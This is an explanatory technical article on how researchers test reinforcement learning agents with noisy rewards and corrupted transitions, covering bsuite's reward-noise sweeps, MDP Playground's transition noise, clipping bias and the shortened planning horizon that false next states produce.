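# Testing reinforcement learning agents with noisy rewards and corrupted transitions

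## What an agent learns from, and how a tester corrupts it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to make decisions by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well the action served the task. Over many repetitions, it learns to favour the actions that bring the most reward in the long run. Engineers have used the method for video games, robots, driving and energy management, and more recently for language models.

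The data an agent learns from can be wrong. Sensor readings are noisy, logging software misfiles entries, human labellers make mistakes, and an attacker may benefit from a false reading. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, point out that such errors can compound because the agent builds each new estimate on older ones. Researchers therefore corrupt the data on purpose, using a rule they know exactly, and measure how much worse the agent becomes.

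### Transitions, and how agents learn from them

The usual mathematical model of an agent's task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action.

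A policy, π(a | s), is the agent's rule for acting: the probability of each action in each state. Every step leaves one record (s, a, r, s′), a transition. A run from a starting state to an end is an episode, and its return is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives four steps from now adds 6.56 to the return. The agent looks for a policy with the highest expected return. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on.

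Q-learning, an algorithm from 1989, keeps an estimate of every Q-value and corrects one of them after each transition:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here α is the step size. The update moves the old estimate towards the Q target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′). The reward r and the next state s′ come directly from the record, and a tester can falsify either. The value of the best action in s′ is an estimate, so a mistake about one state spreads to the states that lead to it. When a task has too many states for a table, a neural network computes the Q-values. Such systems usually keep past transitions in a replay memory and train on random batches from it.

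Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes, then makes actions more likely if the return that followed was higher than expected and less likely if it was lower, in proportion to the difference. It then usually discards the batch and collects a new one. Because the return scales the adjustment, one very large false reward can dominate the update from an entire batch.

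In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns without acting, from a fixed dataset of transitions that a person or another policy collected. This suits tasks such as driving, where trial and error is dangerous, but the agent cannot repeat a doubtful measurement. Many offline algorithms also keep the learned policy close to the behaviour in the dataset. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, observe that this precaution can backfire when the data are corrupt, because it keeps the policy close to the corrupted data.

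### A delivery robot's log

In this example, a robot carries a parcel from a depot, along a corridor and through a lobby, to a customer's door. It has two actions, forward and back. Each move gives a reward of -1, except the move that reaches the door, which gives 10 and ends the episode. On this run the robot makes one wrong move, going back from the lobby to the corridor.

| Step | State s | Action a | Reward r | Next state s′ |
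|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | depot | forward | −1 | corridor |
| 2 | corridor | forward | −1 | lobby |
| 3 | lobby | back | −1 | corridor |
| 4 | corridor | forward | −1 | lobby |
| 5 | lobby | forward | +10 | door |

With γ = 0.9, the return from the depot is 3.12, but it would have been 6.2 without the wrong turn. An agent that had finished learning from clean records like these would value "forward" at 10 in the lobby, 8 in the corridor and 6.2 in the depot.

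Now a tester adds Gaussian noise to the rewards, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1.

| Step | State s | Action a | Reward r | Next state s′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | depot | forward | −0.4 | corridor |
| 2 | corridor | forward | −2.3 | lobby |
| 3 | lobby | back | −0.1 | corridor |
| 4 | corridor | forward | −1.2 | lobby |
| 5 | lobby | forward | +10.7 | door |

Every reward is slightly wrong. Steps 2 and 4 record the same action in the same place with different rewards, so the agent has to average over visits to learn the move's true reward.

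In the last version the tester leaves three records alone and scrambles the other two.

| Step | State s | Action a | Reward r | Next state s′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | depot | forward | −1 | corridor |
| 2 | corridor | forward | −1 | **depot** |
| 3 | lobby | back | −1 | corridor |
| 4 | corridor | forward | −1 | lobby |
| 5 | lobby | forward | **−10** | door |

If the Q-values above are the current estimates, the Q target for step 2 should be −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. The false next state lowers it to −1 + 0.9 × 6.2 = 4.58, the same as the value of turning back in the corridor. At step 5 the target falls from 10 to −10, so delivering the parcel looks like the robot's worst action.

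A person reading this log in order would notice that step 2 ends in the depot but step 3 begins in the lobby. Q-learning with a replay memory does not check for this mismatch, because it samples transitions individually at random and its update never compares consecutive records.

### What the tester decides

A tester first has to choose which element to alter. Yang and colleagues corrupted states, actions, rewards and next states one at a time, and then all four together. In *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, Pandian and Baheri (2025) reversed the sign of every positive reward, added slight Gaussian noise to the states and much heavier Gaussian noise to the actions, and shuffled the next states in the later part of a run. They also fixed the random seed so that every algorithm they compared faced the same corruption.

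The corruption rate, ε, is the fraction of the data that the tester alters. Yang and colleagues altered 30% of individual transitions in their opening test, whereas Pandian and Baheri applied their rules to whole trajectories, altering between 20% and 100% of them. These percentages are not comparable, because corrupting 30% of trajectories leaves 70% of episodes intact, while corrupting 30% of transitions may leave none intact. Gaussian reward noise, as in the robot's second log, usually has a rate of 100%.

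Corruption size is the distance between the altered value and the true one. Yang and colleagues scaled their changes to states and actions by the standard deviation of each measured quantity, so that changes to a joint angle and a speed were comparable. For random rewards, they replaced the true value with a draw from a range of −30 to +30 at the basic setting, because smaller random changes had little effect on offline algorithms. This is a sensible way to find a breaking point, but the range is based on what breaks the algorithms rather than on measurements from a real faulty sensor. Some theoretical work sets no limit on corruption size. Under Huber contamination, each observation has probability ε of being replaced by an arbitrary value.

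The tester's remaining choice is whether to corrupt the data randomly or adversarially. Random corruption is drawn from a fixed distribution, regardless of what would harm the agent. To corrupt next states adversarially, Yang and colleagues trained an agent on the clean dataset, then searched within a permitted distance of each true next state for the false state to which that agent assigned the lowest value. An adversarial test can use the same corruption rate and permitted distance as a random one, so that only the direction of each error differs.

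"The Faults in Our π*s" (Behzadan and Munir, 2018), a survey of security problems in deep reinforcement learning, describes the adversary's limits as a budget. The budget may cap both the number of pixels attackers change in a camera image and the number of images they alter. Attackers are also limited by what they know, since those who know the agent's internal parameters can aim better than those who have to guess. Timing matters too, as the survey shows with an attack on trained game-playing agents. The attacker altered only a quarter of the observations, at moments when a wrong action would do a lot of harm, and did as much damage as altering all of them.

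### The faults and attacks behind the rules

Behzadan and Munir describe the parts of a self-driving car that an attacker could reach. An attacker can rearrange obstacles on the road or blind the cameras with a laser. If the reward depends on the GPS-measured distance to a destination, a spoofed signal produces false rewards and eventually a wrong route. An attacker who gets into the replay memory can insert invented transitions or rewrite real ones. If the attacker controls the steering, the car's recorded actions differ from the ones it actually takes.

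Ordinary faults produce much the same patterns without any intruder. The table sets both beside the rules that imitate them.

| Fault or attack | Effect on the record | Rule that imitates it |
|---|---|---|
| Jittery sensor | Readings scatter around the true value | Zero-mean Gaussian noise |
| Drifting sensor | Readings lean one way, and further each day | An offset with a constant sign |
| Lost reading | A stale or default value stands in for the next state | False next states at rate ε |
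| Logging error | Next states end up in the wrong records | Shuffled next states |
| GPS spoofing | The reward reflects a false position | False rewards, random or adversarial |
| Tampering with stored experience | Invented or rewritten transitions | Adversarial corruption within a budget |
| Hijacked steering | The recorded action is not the one performed | Noise on the recorded actions |
| Slipping wheels, moved obstacles | The record is true, but the robot ended up elsewhere | Transition noise |

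These rules only roughly match real faults. Most corrupt each record independently of the others, while a real sensor that fails at noon tends to still be broken at one o'clock. A single rate can also hide the fact that a sensor makes one kind of error more often than another. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) describes a yes/no sensor by its sensitivity, the probability that it detects something that is there, and its specificity, the probability that it reports nothing when nothing is there. A parcel detector on the robot might seldom miss a parcel but often report one that does not exist.

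Rewards have their own sources of error, because in many tasks no instrument measures success. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) lists measurement artifacts, imperfect annotators and automated verification systems among these sources. An automated verifier is a program or model that supplies a language model's reward by marking its answer right or wrong. Yang and colleagues add that an annotator may be an adversary who deliberately gives harmful answers high marks.

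### Three distinctions

Errors with mean zero tend to cancel in an average. If the robot drove forward from the corridor a thousand times under the Gaussian noise above, the average recorded reward would typically lie within about 0.03 of the true −1. Averaging does not remove bias, so if the meter read half a unit low, the average would stay near −1.5 however many times the robot made the move. Bias can even change which policy is best. With 3 added to every reward, each ordinary move would earn 2, and moving between corridor and lobby for ever would be worth 20 at γ = 0.9, compared with 13 for delivering from the lobby. Zero-mean noise can still bias Q-learning, which takes a maximum over several estimates, because the largest of several noisy numbers tends to be too high.

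A false report is different from a real change in the environment, but a single record isn't enough to tell which occurred. The scrambled step 2 reads corridor, forward, −1, depot. The software may have recorded the wrong place while the robot stands in the lobby, or the robot's wheels may have slipped and it rolled back to the depot. If the report is false, the task is unchanged and the best policy is still the one the agent would have learned from clean data. If the robot really slips, the log is accurate, but the task is harder and a good policy should allow for slipping.

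Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* that a false observation leaves the true state alone and affects the rest of the run only if it changes the agent's decision, whereas a single real change of state affects everything that follows. The field's terms don't make this distinction clear. Yang and colleagues use "dynamics corruption" to mean a false next state in a dataset. In *MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019), a set of small artificial environments for testing agents, transition noise actually moves the agent to a random wrong state. Here, "next-state corruption" means the false report and "transition noise" means the real movement.

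The effect of corruption also depends on whether it happens during or after training. Corruption during training, which security researchers call poisoning, changes the policy the agent learns, and repairing the sensor afterward doesn't fix that policy. Corruption after training leaves the policy unchanged and misleads the agent only while the fault lasts. Tests of trained agents with faulty sensors measure this effect separately. Corrupted rewards matter only during training, because the agent no longer uses the reward afterward, so Schott and colleagues leave altered reward functions out of their survey.

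### Why testers score agents in a clean environment

The reward an agent collects while training on corrupted data is a misleading measure of how well it has learned. Suppose a tester reverses the sign of every reward in the delivery task and then grades robots by those reversed rewards. Each ordinary move now earns 1 and a delivery earns -10, so a robot that wanders forever without delivering a parcel gets the highest score. Transition noise distorts the score more subtly. A robot that has learned the right route still loses reward each time the floor throws it back, so its score is lower because of bad luck, not poor learning.

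In clean evaluation, the tester removes the corruption before scoring the agent. Rajan and colleagues trained agents in noisy environments, then ran them in the same environments without noise to measure the "true" learning. Transition noise with a probability of only 0.02 clearly lowered the rewards that agents collected during training, but it lowered their clean scores much less. Pandian and Baheri likewise scored every method over 50 runs in clean environments and averaged the results over five random seeds.

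A clean score measures what the agent learned. It does not predict how well the robot will perform in a building where the floor stays slippery, which may be what an operator most wants to know when the change in the environment is real. Measuring a clean score also requires a clean environment, which a tester can create in a simulator but not on a public road.

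## Gaussian noise added to rewards: the bsuite tests

The simplest way to corrupt an agent's data is to add a random number to every reward. The standard early version of this test comes from DeepMind, where Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019) released bsuite with the paper *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*. Bsuite is a set of small experiments that each isolate one difficulty, such as memory, exploration or noise. They wanted something like the unit tests programmers run on software. No single environment takes more than 30 minutes, and a full evaluation of their DQN agent cost under $6 at 2019 cloud prices.

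### Five tasks and five noise levels

The noise tests reuse the suite's five basic tasks:

- **Bandit:** the agent picks one of eleven options, which pay 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.
- **MNIST:** the agent sees a handwritten digit and names it, for a reward of 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.
- **Catch:** the agent moves along the bottom row of a small grid to catch a falling block.
- **Cartpole:** the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright.
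- **Mountain car:** the agent drives an underpowered car up a hill.

In the clean version, each task runs with 20 random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a run. For the noisy version, Osband and colleagues add a draw from N(0, σ²) to each reward, with σ set to 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 or 10. They divide the 20 seeds among these levels, so each level gets four runs. The noise is a minor problem at σ = 0.1, but at σ = 10 a wrong answer in the digit task gets a higher recorded reward than a right one about 44% of the time.

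An agent's score depends on its regret, which is the reward the best policy would have collected minus the reward the agent collected. The suite averages regret over 10,000 episodes and converts it to a scale on which 0 matches random choice and 1 matches perfect play from the first episode. In the bandit, random choice earns 0.5 on average, so its regret is 0.5. An agent that averages 0.9 over the whole run has a regret of 0.1, a fifth as much, and scores 0.8.

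This differs from clean evaluation after training because early mistakes count. An agent that finds the best option only in episode 9,000 scores badly even if its final policy is perfect. According to the code's documentation, *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning (bsuite)*, each environment logs its own results, so a tester can measure regret in true rewards while the agent receives noisy ones.

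### How DQN, Bootstrapped DQN and A2C did

DQN (deep Q-network) is Q-learning with a neural network and a replay memory. The suite's version explores by acting at random 5% of the time. Bootstrapped DQN trains several such networks and uses their disagreement to guide exploration. A2C (advantage actor-critic) is a policy-gradient method that also learns to predict the return. The suite's version has a recurrent network, which gives it a memory.

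Osband and colleagues report that DQN did quite well under noise and that Bootstrapped DQN did about the same, except in exploration, where it did much better. A2C typically did worse than both on everything except memory. They show the scores as charts, but *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which introduced DreamerV3, gives the numbers. The averages in the last row come from the five rows above it.

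| Task | DQN, clean | DQN, noisy | Bootstrapped DQN, clean | Bootstrapped DQN, noisy | A2C, clean | A2C, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| MNIST | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Catch | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| Cartpole | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Mountain car | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
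| Average | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.28 |

Each noisy score combines results from all five noise levels, so it doesn't show how performance declines as noise increases. DQN's 0.58 on Catch could mean a moderate loss at every level, or near-perfect play up to σ = 1 and almost total failure at 3 and 10. A2C scores 0.10 on mountain car with and without noise, but a random agent also scores 0.10 there, so the steady score isn't evidence of robustness.

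Both DQN agents lost little performance on Cartpole and mountain car but a great deal on MNIST, probably because of how many rewards they saw. A bandit or MNIST episode contains a single reward, while a Cartpole episode contains one for every step that the pole stays up, so the agent has far more noisy rewards to average.

The suite also reports a summary score for noise, on which Bootstrapped DQN leads DQN by 0.61 to 0.51. That lead is misleading because the summary averages eight experiments, three of them outside this sweep. One of the three is "stochastic deep sea", a hard exploration problem with random transitions and reward noise of σ = 1, where Bootstrapped DQN scores 0.90 and DQN scores 0. On the five noisy tasks in the table, the two agents are level, and DreamerV3, a much newer design, also averages 0.68.

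### Why zero-mean noise costs samples

With noise ξ added to the reward, the Q target becomes

$$y = r + \xi + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'), \qquad \xi \sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

With the current Q-values held fixed, the noise doesn't change the expected value of y, because ξ averages zero. It raises the variance of y by σ², because ξ is independent of everything else in the formula. The delivery robot's target for driving from the lobby to the door is still 10 on average, but at σ = 10 about one target in six falls below zero.

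Q-learning with a fixed step size α never fully averages out this variance, because it gives recent samples more weight than old ones. For an action that ends the episode, the estimate keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of σ√(α/(2 − α)), however long training lasts. With α = 0.1, that is 0.23 at σ = 1 and 2.3 at σ = 10. A smaller step size reduces the fluctuation but slows learning.

How many samples does an agent need to tell two actions apart? Suppose their true rewards differ by Δ and the agent tries each n times. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is σ√(2/n). Setting it to half of Δ, which leaves about a 2% chance of ranking the actions wrongly, gives

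$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} = \frac{\Delta}{2} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n = \frac{8\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

With Δ = 0.5, each action needs 32 samples at σ = 1 and 3,200 at σ = 10, because the number of samples needed grows with the square of σ.

In the bandit, neighbouring options differ by 0.1. Telling the best from the second best takes 8 samples of each at σ = 0.1, 800 at σ = 1 and 7,200 at σ = 3. Sampling two options 7,200 times each takes more than the 10,000 episodes in a run, so no agent can reliably find the best option at σ = 3 or σ = 10, though one that settles for the second best still scores 0.8. A low score at σ = 10 may therefore reflect the length of the test more than the algorithm.

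### How clipping turns noise into bias

Programmers often clip rewards to a fixed range so that extreme values don't destabilise a neural network. If the noise is added before the clipping, it no longer averages out.

Take a true reward of 1, noise with σ = 1 and a permitted range of −1 to 1. Half of the noisy rewards exceed 1, and clipping pulls all of them back to exactly 1. The other half fall below 1 and mostly keep their errors. The downward errors now have nothing to balance them, and the average recorded reward is

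$$1 - \int_0^2 P(Z > t)\,dt \approx 0.61$$

where Z is a standard normal variable. A true reward of 0 still averages 0, because clipping trims both sides equally.

When noisy rewards are clipped to [−1, 1], adding the same noise to every action shrinks the gaps between the actions' average immediate rewards but keeps their order. If the noise differs between actions, the order can change. For example, an action that always gives a reward of 0.8 will look better than one that gives 1 plus Gaussian noise with σ = 1, because clipping lowers the second action's average to 0.61.

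A test can introduce this bias by accident. AutoML's *Source code for dacbench.wrappers.reward_noise_wrapper*, part of a library of tasks in which agents tune other algorithms, adds noise to the reward and then clips the sum to the task's permitted range. If the true rewards are near the edge of that range, the agent faces bias as well as noise. Researchers can avoid this by clipping the true reward before adding the noise, provided the agent doesn't clip rewards itself.

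### Learning the reward separately

One remedy is to average the rewards before using them to update the value estimates. *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Romoff, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) trains a second neural network to predict the reward from the transition. The agent then updates its value function with the predicted reward instead of the observed one.

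In a small task the predictor can be a table that stores the mean of the N rewards seen so far for each transition. The variance of that mean is σ²/N. Romoff and colleagues compare the variance of the ordinary target, G, with that of the target built on the mean reward, Ĝ. Their result simplifies to

$$\operatorname{var}[\hat G] - \operatorname{var}[G] = -\left(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\right)\left(\operatorname{var}[r] + 2\operatorname{cov}[r, \gamma V(s')]\right)$$

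The new target varies less whenever the reward and the next state's value, V(s′), have a covariance of zero or more, as they do when the noise is independent. Learning a reward from scratch still takes 8σ²/Δ² samples, because the predictor adds no information. But it keeps each noisy draw from going straight into the value estimates, and a neural network can apply what it learns in one state to similar states.

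The tests used four simulated robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with ten seeds each. The agent was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. The table gives average returns over the last 100 episodes.

| Robot | PPO, σ = 0 | PPO, σ = 0.4 | PPO with predictor, σ = 0 | PPO with predictor, σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,855 | 844 | 1,832 | 1,580 |
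| Walker2d | 2,341 | 400 | 2,456 | 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,392 | −131 | 1,245 | 563 |
| Reacher | −6.5 | −29.1 | −7.1 | −25.7 |

Noise of 0.4, far below bsuite's 10, ruined plain PPO's performance on two of the robots. Policy-gradient methods learn from returns, which accumulate the noise in each reward over an episode. With γ = 0.99, independent noise of standard deviation σ in every reward gives the return of a long episode a standard deviation of about 7σ.

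Romoff and colleagues report an average improvement of 176% at σ = 0.4, including 494% on HalfCheetah. These percentages should be interpreted carefully because each gain is divided by the difference between the better of two baselines and a random policy, which becomes tiny under heavy noise. The HalfCheetah agent with the 494% improvement kept well under half of the return it earned without noise. The clearest success was in the Atari game Breakout, where A2C's average return fell from 252 to 7 at σ = 0.4, while the version with a predictor fell only from 271 to 210. In Pong at the same noise level, every version played about as badly as a random agent. The Atari results come from three seeds.

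Without noise, the predictor made agents slightly worse on average, by 8% on the robots and 9% on Atari, because a learned reward is never exactly right. On HalfCheetah, the predictor's mean squared error stayed between 0.004 and 0.006 at every noise level, while the error of the observed reward rose from 0 to 0.16. The predictor also needs the action as an input when the reward depends on it. Reacher's reward includes a penalty for motor effort, and a predictor that received only the state brought the clean return down to −100, far below a random policy's −43. Some runs diverged because the predictor was inaccurate early in training, so Romoff and colleagues blended its output with the observed reward during that period.

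Since the predictor learns the average recorded reward, it faithfully learns any bias too. It would put the clipped reward above at 0.61.

### What four seeds per level can establish

A 95% confidence interval for an average score extends about 1.6 standard deviations either side of the average with four runs, and about 0.47 with 20. If scores at one noise level have a standard deviation of 0.1 across runs, the interval is about ±0.16 with bsuite's four seeds and would be about ±0.05 with 20.

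Four runs per task at each noise level are enough to show a collapse from 0.9 to 0.2, but too few to rank two agents whose scores at σ = 3 differ by 0.05. They can also miss occasional failures, since an agent that fails in one run out of five has a 41% chance of succeeding in all four. Each level also has its own seeds, so a small drop between two levels may be due to chance. Pooling five tasks at five levels gives 100 runs per agent, and A2C's deficit against DQN over those runs is too large and too consistent to be due to chance.

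More seeds would not show whether the result is due to the algorithm or to one implementation of it. On a reduced version of the suite, ICLR Blogposts' *bsuite applications* compared two implementations of DQN and found that the one included with bsuite performed significantly better, perhaps because its developers had chosen its settings with these tasks in mind. According to a note on a later version of *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning (bsuite)*, the update affects agents' scores, so old and new results may not be comparable. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the code as archived and last updated in April 2024.

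Later noise studies vary in the number of runs they use. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025), which adds Gaussian noise to observations instead of rewards, used 12 seeds for each combination of task and noise setting when agents received numerical states, and five when they received images.

### Reward noise in 2025 and 2026

MDP Playground also offers Gaussian reward noise, and this kind of test has outlasted bsuite as a short robustness check on new algorithms. The closest recent match to the original sweep is in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025), which tests a method for inferring a pretrained agent's task from a few episodes of rewards. The true rewards lie between −1 and 1, and σ goes up to 10. The method converged more slowly as σ rose, and retuning it for σ = 10 helped only slightly, as expected from the sample calculation.

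Other tests use a single noise level. *Reward Inflation* (2026) studies a method that steadily changes the scale of rewards during training, and tests it with Gaussian noise added to observations, rewards and actions in four MuJoCo tasks. The noise reduced performance both with and without the method, and the agent with 2% inflation did as well as the ordinary one or slightly better. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) adds N(0, 1) noise to the reward model score that guides a language model's choice of words, but grades the finished answers with the original score. Its method passes the reward through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens extreme values. The method scored 3.31 with noise and 3.33 without in one setting, and 3.40 both times in the other. Grading with the original score was a sensible precaution, because a sigmoid is a soft form of clipping and can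 bias an average in the same way.

*Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (2025) deliberately adds zero-mean Gaussian noise to rewards during training to make Q-values more variable, which is meant to lead the agent to try a wider range of behaviour. The bsuite scores may hint at this effect. In the results reported in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, PPO scored 0.38 on the clean bandit and 0.61 on the noisy one, perhaps because the noise led it to abandon a poor option that it had settled on too early.

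All of these tests assume that errors average to zero, but *RLNVR* (2025) argues that unverified real-world feedback often has systematic biases and changes over time. *Score-Based One-step MeanFlow Policy Optimization* (2026) tests both zero-mean and systematic errors. In one experiment, each reward has a new Gaussian error, so repeating an action helps average out the noise. The other adds a fixed bump to the reward for one region of actions, so repeating an action there gives the same error every time.

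## Random next states: the MDP Playground tests

Reward noise changes only the reward, so the agent still sees which state each action led to. MDP Playground lets a tester add noise to that next state as well. Rajan and colleagues released the first version in September 2019, a month after bsuite, and last revised their paper in July 2023. Bsuite collects existing tasks, whereas MDP Playground generates new ones from settings such as the number of states, the delay before a reward and the amount of noise. A tester can therefore change one source of difficulty and keep the others fixed.

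### Eight states, one of them rewarding

Rajan and colleagues ran their main noise tests in an environment with eight states and eight actions. From any state, each action leads to a different one of the eight, so the agent can reach any state in one step. Two states are terminal, so entering either ends the episode. One of the other six gives a reward of 1 each time the agent enters it. One action in that state leads back to it, so a perfect agent collects a total reward of 100 in an episode of the maximum length, 100 steps.

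Transition noise is a probability, p. At each step the environment makes the correct move with probability 1 − p and otherwise moves the agent to one of the seven other states at random. The package's documentation, AutoML's *mdp playground.envs.rl toy env.RLToyEnv*, specifies that the noise is applied independently at each step, so it resembles an occasional slip more than a persistent fault. In MDP Playground's continuous tasks, where the agent steers a point towards a target, the same setting is the standard deviation of Gaussian noise on the point's position, so a value of 0.02 in those tasks is not comparable to a p of 0.02.

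Reward noise works as in bsuite, and rewards of zero receive it too.

The test covered three agents: DQN, Rainbow and A3C. Rainbow is DQN with several refinements, including Q targets that sum the rewards of several steps. A3C is closely related to A2C and uses several copies of the agent to collect data in parallel. DQN and Rainbow trained for 20,000 steps, while A3C, which learns more slowly, trained for 150,000.

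A full DQN run took about 35 seconds on one core of a laptop, so Rajan and colleagues could run 100 seeds at every noise level, compared with four in bsuite. With 100 runs, a 95% confidence interval extends 0.2 standard deviations on either side of the average. They also repeated many of the experiments with another 100 seeds and got the same qualitative results.

Using more seeds doesn't remove the influence of the agents' settings, though. Rajan and colleagues chose these settings by hand in the noise-free environment, with three runs per candidate, so the scores under noise come from agents tuned without it. When they moved some of the agents to a newer version of the software library, the old settings no longer reproduced the earlier results.

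### Low scores in training, good policies afterwards

Training rewards fell gradually as either kind of noise increased. All the agents seemed more sensitive to transition noise. It clearly hindered them at p = 0.02, but they still made progress under reward noise with σ = 1, which is as large as the reward itself.

Transition noise lowered clean scores much less, because the agents had often learned the task well. Rajan and colleagues found no such recovery in clean scores after training with reward noise. Q-learning with a table and two similar table-based methods gave qualitatively similar results to the neural networks.

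Rajan and colleagues conjecture that the difference may arise because errors from different noisy transitions cancel out during training while errors in rewards do not, or because transition noise helps the agent explore. The first explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because zero-mean reward noise also cancels in an average. The second has some evidence. In an earlier version of the tests, with ten seeds, they found that A3C scored better in clean evaluation after training with some transition noise than after training with none. DQN also improved slightly. A3C probably explored too little on its own, and the random moves took it to states it would otherwise have missed. When they varied both kinds of noise together, A3C clearly benefited from transition noise only when σ was at most 1.

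### How much a perfect agent would lose

Much of the gap between training and clean scores has a simpler cause, which follows from the rules of the environment. Take an agent that already knows the best action in every state. At each step the noise sends it to a wrong state with probability p, and two of the seven wrong states are terminal. The episode therefore ends early with probability q = 2p/7 per step, and the agent's expected reward over 100 steps is

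$$(1-p)\,\frac{1-(1-q)^{100}}{q}$$

The table gives the result for a few noise levels, chosen here for illustration.

| Transition noise p | Episodes that hit a terminal state | Perfect agent's reward with noise | Perfect agent's reward without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 25% | 86 | 100 |
| 0.02 | 44% | 75 | 100 |
| 0.10 | 94% | 30 | 100 |

At p = 0.02, even a perfect agent loses 25 of 100 possible points of reward. Missed rewards account for two of those points, and episodes that end early account for the other 23. The "clear handicap" in the training scores therefore depends heavily on the two terminal states. Without them, a perfect agent in the same environment would collect 98 points.

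Reward noise has no comparable effect on the score. With σ = 1, the recorded total for a perfect episode varies around 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and the average over 200 episodes is accurate to within a point or two. A low training score under reward noise therefore means that the agent has failed to learn, and it fails in clean evaluation too. Under transition noise, a low training score may instead mean only that the environment keeps ending the agent's episodes.

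Comparing p = 0.02 directly with σ = 1 is also misleading, because the two are on different scales. One way to compare them is by how much each makes the Q target vary. With γ = 0.95 and no time limit, the perfect agent at p = 0.02 can expect a return of nearly 18 from any point in the episode, and about one move in 175 reduces that to zero. This gives the Q target of the best action a standard deviation of about 1.35, so by this measure p = 0.02 adds somewhat more noise than σ = 1.

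Part of the gap comes from exploration rather than noise. DQN still took a random action 1% of the time at the end of training, and Rajan and colleagues switched this off in clean evaluation. A quarter of the random actions lead to a terminal state, so exploration alone would cut short about 22% of a perfect agent's training episodes.

### The same noise in Atari games

Rajan and colleagues repeated the tests on four Atari games: Beam Rider, Breakout, Qbert and Space Invaders. They ran each agent with five seeds for 10 million steps. A tester can't list every possible next state in a video game, so the transition noise replaces the agent's chosen action with a different one. This disturbs the game less than a jump to a random state would, because the game still continues from its current state.

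Scores fell on average as the noise rose, though Rainbow did better with some noise in Space Invaders. Rajan and colleagues point out that a small amount of such noise is almost the same as random exploration, so it can help an agent whose exploration was badly tuned. They compared the games with the eight-state environment using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the noise levels rank in the same order by score in both. It averaged 0.87 for transition noise and 0.73 for reward noise. Each comparison had only five noise levels, so a single correlation of 0.7 could easily arise by chance, but nine of the 12 for transition noise were 0.9 or higher. The correlation does not measure how much the scores fell.

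Reward noise was harder to transfer to Atari. The agents learned nothing at the noise levels used in the eight-state environment, so Rajan and colleagues had to use far smaller ones, probably because non-zero rewards are much rarer in the games. A default setting in their software also amplified the noise by replacing every reward with −1, 0 or 1 according to its sign. Most steps in an Atari game give a reward of zero, and on those steps the setting turns even a noise of 0.01 into a reward of 1. They switched to ordinary clipping between −1 and 1, which avoids that problem but still distorts averages near the edges of the range.

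### How false next states make an agent short-sighted

In the eight-state environment, the reward is always one move away, so the agent never has to plan. For any p below 7/8, the action that aims at the rewarding state is still best, because the intended state is still the most likely outcome. A task with distant rewards is more vulnerable. The reason is easiest to see with next-state corruption, where only the recorded next state is wrong.

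Suppose that a task has no terminal states and that the agent stores its Q-values in a table. With probability ε, a tester replaces the recorded next state with one drawn uniformly from all the states, the true one included. States, actions and rewards stay correct. The average Q target for an action that really leads to s′ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[y] = r + \gamma(1-\varepsilon)\max_{a'}Q(s',a') + \gamma\varepsilon\,\bar V$$

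where V̄ is the average, over all states, of the best Q-value in each. The last term is the same for every state and action, so it cannot change which action looks best. What remains is the ordinary Q target with a smaller discount factor, γ(1 − ε) in place of γ.

Q-learning settles where each Q-value equals its own average target. Solving for that point gives

$$\tilde Q(s,a) = Q_{\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}(s,a) + \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\,\bar V_{\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$$

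Here Q with the subscript γ(1 − ε) is the correct Q-value for an agent with that smaller discount factor, and V̄ with the same subscript is the corresponding average. The agent's Q-values are those of a more impatient agent plus a constant, so the two agents have the same preferences.

With γ = 0.95 and one next state in ten false (ε = 0.1), the effective discount factor is 0.855. A common rule of thumb puts an agent's planning horizon at 1/(1 − γ) steps, so the horizon falls from 20 steps to about 7. Setting γ closer to 1 helps little, because the effective horizon cannot exceed 1/ε, which is 10 steps here.

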